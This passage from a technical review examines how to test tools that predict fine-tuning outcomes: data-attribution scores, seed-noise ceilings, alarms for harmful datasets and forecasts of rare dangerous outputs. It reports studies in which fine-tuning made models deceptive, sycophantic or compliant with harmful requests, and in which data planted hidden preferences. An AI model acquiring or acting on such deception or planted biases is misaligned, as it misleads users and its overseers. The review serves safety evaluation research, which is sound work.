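| C, D | −1 | 55 | 59 | 57 |

The sums put the top two subsets in the wrong order and the rest in the right order, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If a second query had a ρ of 0.2, the LDS would be 0.5.

The test takes M × R training runs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and between 5 and 100 seeds, or 500 to 10,000 runs per setting. Testing more queries requires no extra training. *From Data to Behavior* reports a fine-tuning run of a 14-billion-parameter model that took 2,519 seconds of chip time. Repeating it 500 times would take about 350 chip-hours, which many developers could afford. Training Olmo 3 500 times would cost about $1.4 billion.

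### Why seed noise limits every score

In the example, seed 1 alone would have given a ρ of 0.4, and seed 2 alone would have given 0.8. The attribution scores were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the randomness of training.

This randomness sets a noise ceiling. Suppose the subsets' true average outcomes have a standard deviation of s, and a single run scatters around its true average with a standard deviation of σ. Even a predictor that knew every true average could reach only a correlation of

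$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/R}}$$

because the researcher compares it with averages of R noisy runs. If s is 1 point and σ is 2 points, the ceiling is 0.45 with one seed and 0.89 with 16. The ceiling on the rank correlation is similar if the outcomes roughly follow a bell curve.

The effect of a single example is usually far smaller than the noise. Suppose removing one example lowers a score by 0.01 points and σ is again 2. Measuring this effect with a standard error half its size would take 320,000 runs with the example and another 320,000 without it. Random subsets make an easier test because they differ in many examples at once, so their true outcomes are further apart. This probably explains part of the gap between the two tests in *dattri*.

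Researchers can estimate the ceiling by training with two separate sets of seeds. If the averages from the two sets correlate at 0.5, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.71 with either one. An LDS of 0.4 would then be more than half of what is possible, but it would be a weak result if the ceiling were near 1.

The seed doesn't have to remain a complete mystery until the end of a run, since a developer can watch how the run begins. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo and colleagues divide the squared error of the best possible forecast after c steps of training into two parts:

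$$\text{error}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid I_c) - \operatorname{Var}(f \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{falls with more probing}}$$

I_c is all the information available to the predictor after c steps, and I_∞ is a complete record of the training. No early observation can remove the floor. The other part of the error shrinks as the probe gets longer, but Luo and colleagues argue that once training has settled, it can't shrink faster than a constant times c^(−α), where α depends on the task. At that rate, halving this part of the error takes a probe twice as long if α is 1 and four times as long if α is 0.5.

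The study used 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task and probe length. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, probes of a few steps were nearly as informative as longer ones. For GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the uncertainty lasted much longer, and short probes gave unstable predictions. For tasks with ambiguous or noisy labels, longer probes helped little.

These experiments measured how much repeated runs varied, which is only a proxy for forecast error. The estimated floor is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out. By the formula, the floor should be very small, because a complete record of a run would reveal the final model and leave only the randomness of the test. The estimate is therefore better understood as the uncertainty that practical probes don't remove. A trial with a different seed provides information about the dataset and settings, but a probe can reveal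 the effects of a run's random choices only if it is the start of that run.

### Predicting changes to one particular run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids seed noise by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the outcome depends only on which examples the training includes. The method predicts how this specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas earlier methods predicted the average over new runs.

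MAGIC calculates a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the entire training process. Give each example i a weight w_i that is normally 1, and multiply its loss by that weight during training. The metagradient measures how much the outcome would change with a tiny change in each weight. The prediction for any other set of weights is

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

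Removing an example means setting its weight to 0, which subtracts its derivative from the prediction. Unlike the older formula, this one doesn't assume that training has reached the best solution. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient yields predictions for every possible subset. But each query needs its own metagradient, and calculating one takes about as much computation as training the model.

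MAGIC predicted the results of retraining far better than earlier methods did. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on instruction data, then repeatedly removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while the older methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the older methods.

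MAGIC works only if training responds smoothly to the data, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the outcome. Training doesn't behave this way under many standard recipes, but researchers can often adjust them so that it does.

Long training runs are a further obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10^53, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth let the calculation finish, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. The 12 subsets used per seed were enough to rule out a correlation near 0.9 but not one of 0.4.

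MAGIC worked over short stretches of training. Its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps from a 152-million-parameter model as it learned to add and then multiply. A method that needed less compute and used the gradients from a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. With the smaller model, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 when the window was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so the length may not be the only cause.

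Lee and colleagues also compared scores for the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A list of the most harmful documents for one run would therefore be nearly useless for another, even if it were accurate for the first. Broader patterns did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, for instance, were consistently over-represented among the blocks with the largest effects, both helpful and harmful.

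Whether influence functions work on language models depends on which version is used and for what purpose. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual approximations performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse of H, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the loose connection between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. MAGIC avoids the first two problems and predicts the effects of small changes to a fine-tuning run very well. But it needs the original run to be finished, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start that run.

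### What a high LDS leaves untested

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of effects. To plot older methods' predictions against the true losses, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions to match the spread of the real results, but they didn't have to do this for MAGIC.

Averaging over queries can hide a complete failure on some of them. If 19 queries have a ρ of 0.9 and one has a ρ of 0, the LDS is still about 0.86. The failed query could be the only one that concerns a dangerous behaviour.

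The LDS also depends on adding up scores, which assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the dataset. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin et al., 2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if its data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group is equally useful, so a fair division of the credit gives each a score of 1/4, and the scores of any two groups add up to 1/2. Yet the model succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two. Because the sums are identical, the LDS for these pairs is undefined, even though a tool that used the rule would predict every outcome correctly.

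Their experiments show the same loss of information. The researchers fitted several prediction tools to the results of training small models on different combinations of eight data groups. One tool's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes of training on new combinations. When the researchers reduced the same tool to one score per group and added up the scores, the correlation fell to 0.39. A tool can therefore have a low LDS because the effects don't add up, even if it predicts them well.

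How much this matters depends on the task. Heidari and colleagues designed the eight-group task to have strong interactions. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different selections of documents about sport and music. An additive tool reached an R² of 0.58 on new selections, and their best tool, which allows for interactions, reached 0.73. Interactions can also change during training. In another experiment, two halves of the same arithmetic data reinforced each other while the model was learning the skill but were redundant by the end.

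Random subsets rarely test the removals a developer cares about. Suppose three documents contain the same dangerous fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. A random removal of 1% of the data removes all three about once in a million draws. A tool could reach a near-perfect LDS on random removals while wrongly predicting that deleting all three documents would make no difference.

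Heidari and colleagues tested this kind of removal in a task with 24 data groups, where three interchangeable groups taught each required piece of knowledge. Removing one of the three changes little, but removing all three destroys the ability. On random combinations of groups, a tool that allowed for interactions among up to three groups had a squared error equal to 27% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 67% for the additive tool. But when the researchers removed all three groups that taught one piece of knowledge, the interaction tool's typical error was more than twice the additive tool's.

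Lee and colleagues found a similar gap with their synthetic arithmetic data. Individual worked examples had large effects in both directions, which cancelled out to an average score close to zero. Adding up the scores would suggest that the model hardly needed them. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The scores came from 100 steps of training and the removal test lasted much longer, which probably explains some of the gap. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

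### Tests that change the data on purpose

Some researchers test a method on its intended use instead of on random subsets. They remove the examples that the method ranks highest, retrain, and check whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does when they remove random examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied this test to a problem that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers collected 150 requests that showed the difference and averaged the change in the model's internal activity between the refusals and the compliant answers. They ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this average.

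Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 prompts from real users. Keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. This is strong evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour, because the researchers actually retrained the model, the test prompts came from a different source than the ones used to build the detector, and removing the pairs did not worsen scores for maths, instruction following or needless refusals.

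Goodfire's ranking performed best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but a language-model judge and a gradient-based method both did better at the smallest removal. The ranking's main advantage may be cost, since ranking the full dataset took about $30 of computing once the detector existed, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Removing the data from the four worst of the twenty language models that wrote the training responses was simpler and cut harmful responses the most, by 84%.

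Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) also found in *DAUNCE* that the best method can depend on how much data the test removes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 maths examples and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of following instructions, then retrained without the top-ranked examples. In maths, their method beat LoGra, an efficient gradient-based method, at every removal size. On instruction following, it was slightly behind after removing 5,000 examples and well ahead after larger removals. They started at 5,000 because they had seen no significant difference at smaller sizes, so readers can infer little from the published comparison about removing a few hundred bad examples.

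Success on a practical task also doesn't guarantee that a method can predict retraining. One task in *dattri* was to find mislabeled training examples in neural-network datasets. Two of the nine methods beat chance at this task but not on the LDS, and another did the reverse.

*DATE-LM* (2025) compares methods on three uses for language models: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the examples from which a model learned a fact. No single method was best at all three, and simple baselines that involve no attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how the test was designed. For example, a method can appear good at tracing facts by matching words, since a document that teaches a fact about Marie Curie will usually contain her name. *DATE-LM* tries to correct for such shortcuts. A developer should ask for the same correction when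 a tool is said to find the source of a behaviour, because a keyword search may find many of the same examples.

### What carries over to predictors of whole runs

The noise ceiling is usually higher for predictors of whole runs, because two different datasets tend to produce more different models than two random halves of one dataset. Suppose single runs vary by two points. If outcomes have a standard deviation of about 17.5 points, as TuneAhead's do, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.99 with one seed per dataset. Among cleaned versions of a single dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ceiling would be 0.6. A correlation of 0.55 among the cleaned versions could be a better result than 0.9 among the more varied datasets, so a study should report the ceiling alongside the correlation.

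The LDS itself is mostly unnecessary for whole runs. A tool like TuneAhead makes one forecast for the entire dataset, so researchers can check that forecast, including its size, directly against the outcome. But some behaviour predictors still add up contributions from individual examples. The forecasts in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* are averages over preference pairs, so each pair adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. Such a tool can't represent a case where any one of three documents is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers should test it by removing whole groups of related examples as well as random samples.

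A developer deciding whether to train can't use MAGIC's fixed-seed approach either, because it differentiates through a run that has already happened. Other attribution methods may not need the finished model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated scores for a fine-tuning dataset using GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The LDS was 0.18 with the model before fine-tuning and 0.16 with the model after. Both are low, but training on the 60% of examples with the highest scores from either model gave a lower loss than training on a random 60%.

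Their experiments with proxy models also matter to developers who rely on small runs. For an image classifier, a proxy with the same basic design and a quarter of the parameters had an LDS of 0.28, close to the 0.32 from a proxy identical to the target. A proxy with a different design and more than twice as many parameters had an LDS of 0.10. If language models behave similarly, a small model from the same family may be a better guide than a larger one from another family.

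Rankings are unstable across seeds, which suggests that developers should trust forecasts about a whole dataset, or a large part of it, more than lists of individual examples to remove. To test such a list, a team can rank the examples using one run, remove the top of the list, and retrain with several new seeds. It should compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random, and with a method that takes little compute, such as removing the pairs in which the preferred response complies with a harmful request.

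This test can be more demanding for tools that predict whole training runs. Goodfire's method identified which pairs to remove but did not predict that harmful responses would fall by 63%. If a tool is presented as a replacement for training, its developers should record the rate it predicts before each retraining run, so that the test measures the forecast's error as well as whether the behaviour fell.

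## Errors on rare and dangerous traits

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 fine-tuning datasets. Ten of them would each raise the model's rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points, and the other 990 would have no effect. A tool that forecasts no change for every dataset has an average error of 0.4 percentage points and is exactly right for 99% of the datasets, but it misses all ten harmful ones. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a tool will catch the worst cases, and a high correlation can be just as misleading.

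### Four forecasts of hidden preferences

*From Data to Behavior*, by Wang and colleagues, gives both the forecast and the actual result for each dataset, so readers can check individual errors. The datasets use subliminal learning to teach a liking for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The method adds the dataset's average internal activity to the untrained model's activity while it answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", and the forecast is how often the answers name the target. It takes a separate average for each layer, using only the last token of each training example, and replaces the activation a at layer l with

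$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

where h̄ is the dataset's average and α sets the strength of the addition. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at high values it produces nonsense.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that name the target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast | Actual change | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
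| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The forecast changes are in the same order as the actual changes, so their rank correlation is 1. Yet the forecast for Reagan is 76 points too low, and the one for New York is 80 points too high and has the wrong sign. The paper does not report this correlation, which is calculated here from only four cases. A random ordering of four cases would be correct one time in 24. The forecast changes differ by only 0.2 points between Reagan and Panda and 0.4 points between the UK and New York, so a new sample of answers could easily alter the order. The forecasts' rank correlation with the final rates, instead of the changes, is −0.4.

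The New York result probably has little to do with the hidden preference. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference reduced the model's rate of naming New York even further, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the model trained on the New York dataset named the city slightly more often. The method may have detected a real signal in the data but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning itself. It also did not flag the ordinary data.

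The choice of α also favours the method. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas a developer would have to choose α before knowing the outcome. If "best" means the highest rate, as the paper's appendix suggests, the method can't forecast a fall, because α = 0 always gives the untrained model's rate. Tuning α doesn't correct the Reagan forecast either. In a separate test of values from −3 to 3, using up to 256 training examples, the highest rate was 21.4%.

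Results on the other two models were mixed. In Qwen2.5-32B, the preference for pandas rose by 61.8 points and the preference for New York by 2.2, but the method forecast 21.6 for pandas and 23.4 for New York, which reverses their order. In Gemma-3-12B, both preferences rose by less than two points, and the method detected the rise for New York but not for pandas. Over all eight cases, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual changes is about 0.64.

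Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The untrained model did so 40.75% of the time.

| Dataset | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.85 | 47.25 |

Here the errors are much smaller, at 4.0 points on average, but the rank correlation is −0.6. Forecasting no change for every dataset would have given an average error of 4.2 points, so the method barely improves on that.

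### The case for using it as an alarm

Wang and colleagues tested two alternatives. They searched the data for related words, and they asked GPT-4o to look for hidden signals, using a prompt that explained subliminal learning and listed themes to watch for. Both methods gave every dataset a score of zero. A tool that forecasts 22% when the answer is 98% is inaccurate, but it would still have given the developer a reason to investigate the Reagan data.

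Wang and colleagues report that the method uses about 20% of the GPU time that fine-tuning does. The share was 18% to 27% in the two timed comparisons on Qwen3-14B and 10% to 12% on Gemma. Four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to forecast a rise, from 9.4% to 15.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this was easier than forecasting from a mixture of ordinary and biased data, because every example came from the biased teacher.

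When used as an alarm, the method detected all three rises on Qwen3-14B and raised no false alarms on the ordinary data. But Wang and colleagues set a forecast to zero if it differed from the untrained model's rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. Without the thresholds or the original forecasts, a developer can't tell how close the ordinary data came to raising a false alarm.

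### How much the harm varies

An alarm is most useful if harm differs greatly between runs, and emergent misalignment does. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets chosen to cause it, with the same settings each time. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the subject of the training data. The score for each behaviour is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

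$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and the same 13 datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed, to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which was badly damaged.

The near-zero score doesn't prove that Qwen3.8-27B is safe to train on such data. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which in this model adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers because the other 48 use a different design. Training all the weights might have had a larger effect. Ministral's score may be too high, because the model also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability and some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

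Each combination had only one seed, and misalignment doesn't always recur across seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas that paper found that larger models were more susceptible. Its models became misaligned late in training, after they had nearly finished learning the intended task. Stopping early eliminated the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average. A predictor that ignores the length of training would give the same forecast for a run stopped early and a run that continued until the model became misaligned.

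The subject of the training data sometimes matters less than expected. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. Superficial features can matter more. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between harmful and corrective training. The corrective data seemed to restore good behaviour quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once they controlled for response length.

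A single misalignment rate can also hide serious changes. Most studies measure this rate as the share of bad answers to a short list of general questions. On eight such questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers also had a rate of 0.00, but deception rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Even a perfect forecast of the general rate would miss these differences.

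The general rate still tracks the overall amount of harm, and its rank correlation with the average score is 0.84. Some of the large scores for deception also reflect the formula used to calculate them. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception, but its actual rate of deception rose by only 12 percentage points on average, because that rate was already about 70% before training and had little room to rise.

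Some of this variation is predictable before training. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, then fitted a regression to predict how harmless its answers would be after fine-tuning. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variance between questions that weren't used to fit it. But it used only the untrained model's response to the questions, which can't fully determine the outcome, because the researchers found that harmful datasets differed in how much they damaged the same answers.

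### Measures for missed alarms

To judge an alarm, a developer first has to define a harmful run, for example as one that raises the rate of dangerous answers by at least five points. The tool raises an alarm when its forecast P reaches a cut-off c. Two rates then describe its errors:

$$\text{missed-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmful runs with } P < c}{\text{all harmful runs}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless runs with } P \ge c}{\text{all harmless runs}}$$

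A lower cut-off catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. Any tool can reach a missed-alarm rate of zero by flagging everything, so a study should fix the false-alarm rate, say at 10%, and report the missed-alarm rate at that level.

Labels have to come from testing the trained models, not from descriptions of the data. In the safety results above, secure code raised the unsafe rate more than insecure code did. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers, in most cases to the same prompts as the harmful datasets. These controls would be a hard test for false alarms, because a tool couldn't pass by recognising the subject. The controls scored near zero on average, but Ministral trained on secure code scored 0.275, so even a control needs testing before being labelled harmless.

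Error in the worst decile measures how wrong the forecasts are where the harm is greatest. Let W be the tenth of runs with the most harmful outcomes:

$$\text{worst-decile error} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |R_i - P_i|$$

Suppose a tool is wrong by half a point on 90 runs and by 30 points on the ten worst. Its average error is 3.45 points, but its worst-decile error is 30.

This measure makes good tools look slightly worse than they are, because the worst outcomes are partly bad luck. If 100 runs have the same expected outcome and vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of two points, the worst ten will average about 3.5 points above it, so even a perfect tool would seem to underestimate them by that much. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging each outcome over several seeds. They can also check whether the runs with the highest forecasts turn out as badly as the tool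 predicted.

Severity weighting reflects the fact that some misses matter more than others. Give each harmful run a weight s for the damage its model could do:

$$\text{weighted missed-alarm rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{missed}} s_i}{\sum_{\text{harmful}} s_i}$$

Suppose 19 datasets each make a model flatter its users, and a 20th makes it help people build weapons. If each flattery dataset has a weight of 1 and the weapons dataset has a weight of 100, a tool that misses only the weapons dataset has an unweighted missed-alarm rate of 5% and a weighted rate of 84%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the developer should choose them before seeing which datasets the tool missed.

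### Why most alarms can be false

In the opening example, 1% of the 1,000 datasets are harmful. Suppose a tool catches 90% of the harmful datasets and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only one alarm in 12 is real. The tool is right for 900 datasets, while a tool that never raises an alarm is right for 990, so overall accuracy would favour the second tool even though it is useless.

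Whether these results are good enough depends on how the developer uses them. If it discards every flagged dataset, it loses 99 usable ones to avoid nine harmful ones. If it trains on each flagged dataset and tests the resulting model, it needs 108 test runs rather than 1,000. About 0.1% of the datasets that pass are harmful, compared with 1% of all the datasets. That rate may be acceptable when the trait is flattery but not when it is help with weapons.

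The share of alarms that are false grows as harm becomes rarer. If one dataset in 1,000 were harmful, the same tool would raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one real case. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless datasets would not show this problem, because about 90% of the tool's alarms would be real.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

A missed-alarm rate is only as reliable as the number of harmful cases behind it. Suppose a tool really catches a share q of harmful datasets. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them in a test is q^n. To show with 95% confidence that q is above 95%, the test must be large enough that a tool with q = 0.95 would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

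$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The test therefore needs 59 harmful cases with no misses. If the tool misses one, the test needs 93 cases to support the same claim. Showing that the tool catches more than 99% of harmful cases takes 299 cases without a miss, and showing that it catches more than 99.9% takes 2,995.

By the same calculation, catching three out of three shows only that the catch rate is above 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The three rises on Qwen3-14B could show no more than that, even if Wang and colleagues had fixed every setting in advance and the cases were a fair sample.

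Running 59 cases is feasible when the fine-tuning runs are small. The Panda run on Qwen3-14B took 2,519 seconds, and 59 runs of that length would take about 41 hours on one chip. But if only 1% of ordinary datasets are harmful, a researcher would have to train on about 5,900 of them to find 59, which would take over 4,000 hours. So researchers will have to rely mostly on planted behaviours, despite their limits.

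The cases must also differ enough to count separately. Domingues and colleagues have 104 combinations of model and dataset, but only 13 datasets, and six come from a single collection of wrong advice. A tool that detects wrong advice could flag all six and still miss a hidden preference. The figure of 59 is therefore a minimum, and it applies only to the kinds of harm in the test.

### Forecasting a trained model's rare failures

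Some harmful behaviours are so rare that a developer may not see them even after training. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about ten such answers daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from small tests.

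They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour. A query that has never drawn out dangerous instructions may still have a probability of one in 10,000. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each probability p to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

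and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here S(ψ) is that share and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that about one query in n will exceed:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³. The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

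| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability that one query in this number exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries could thus expect that the worst of 100,000 would succeed about one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

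A small average error can hide large misses. The average absolute error here was less than 0.02, mainly because the probabilities themselves were tiny. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

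The forecasts also rely on future queries resembling the tested ones, but real attackers adapt. In the experiments, deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show mathematically that fitting a line to a few of the highest scores usually produces forecasts that are too high. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low. The forecast can be far too low if the test contains no example of a rare and especially harmful kind of query, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries. If 0.15% of queries are of this kind, a test of 100 queries has an 86% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

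In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's examples, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The forecast for the worst prompt in a larger set was equivalent to a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the true chance was 93%. They then fine-tuned the model to make its failures follow the straight line more closely. The forecast became accurate, at about 98%, but the model had become slightly more likely to reveal the password. The main experiment included a rule that blocks updates that would make failures more likely, and in it the forecasts improved and the worst-case risk fell. These were small tests with artificial rare failures, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on natural ones.

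### Why this doesn't replace a forecast of the run

Extreme-value forecasts estimate how often an existing model will fail over many more queries, but a training-outcome predictor has to estimate what a model will be like once it is trained. Nobody can measure that model's elicitation probabilities before training, and the base model's may be a poor guide. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 9.4% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 98.4% afterward, and the first figure would have given a developer no reason to expect the second.

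A developer could also apply the same mathematics to datasets instead of queries. From the harm caused by 100 past datasets, they might estimate how bad the worst of the next 1,000 will be, provided the new datasets are similar to the old ones. That estimate could help them decide how much testing to do, but it wouldn't identify which dataset to reject.

Methods for finished models are more useful for checking a predictor. If a study labels a run harmless because 1,000 sampled answers contained nothing dangerous, it may count the predictor's missed alarm as a correct pass. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limit in OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which lose resolution when events are rare enough. A study needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail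 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of that size from 500 samples by drawing answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then correcting for the alteration. Researchers could use such estimates to decide which of their 59 or more test runs were harmful, then check whether the predictor raised an alarm for each one before training.

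## Tests on datasets, models and training methods the predictor has not seen

A predictor's measured error rate depends on which training runs the researchers test it on. If those runs closely resemble the ones the predictor learned from, a good result shows only that it works on familiar cases. A developer who wants to use a prediction in place of a training run needs evidence from test runs that were as new to the predictor as the skipped run would be.

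### What a random split can hide

The simplest test is to build the predictor on a random portion of the completed runs and test it on the rest. Luo and colleagues tested TuneAhead this way, holding out 28% of the runs. Many of the datasets were altered versions of a few public collections of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and others contained examples that language models had written from the same collections.

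The paper doesn't mention keeping versions of the same source together, so the predictor can be built on some versions and tested on others. For example, it might be built partly on a sample of 10,000 Alpaca examples, then tested on a sample of 9,000 that includes many of the same examples. If a test dataset has ten other versions, the chance that all ten are also in the test set is about three in a million.

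Luo and colleagues don't measure the effect of this overlap. Their typical error of 1.47 points probably understates the error on a dataset from a new source, because the 24 numbers that describe a run may partly identify where its data came from. The predictor could then reuse the scores of that source's other versions.

A random split is still a fair test if future datasets will be further versions of the same sources. In their theoretical paper, Luo and colleagues define a predictor's overall squared error as an average over tasks:

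$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[(P-R)^2 \mid T\big]\Big]$$

where T is a combination of model, dataset and training method. A random split estimates this average for tasks like those in the collection. A developer with a different mix of tasks will have a different average, even if the error on each task stays the same.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A grouped holdout keeps relatives together. For datasets, the test has four steps.

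1. Sort the datasets into families by original source. Synthetic examples belong with the source they came from, and all runs on a dataset belong together, whatever their seeds and settings.
2. Leave out one family and build the predictor on the others, including the choice of features.
3. Forecast the results for the family left out.
4. Repeat for every family, and report the error for each one as well as the overall error.

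Suppose a predictor only identifies a dataset's source and predicts that source's average score. Each of four sources has 50 versions, whose scores have a standard deviation of two points around the source's average. With a random split, the predictor has a typical error of about two points and a correlation of 0.98. If a whole source is held out for testing, it can only predict the average of the other three.

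| Source left out | Its average score | Forecast from the others | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60.0 | +20.0 |
| B | 50 | 56.7 | +6.7 |
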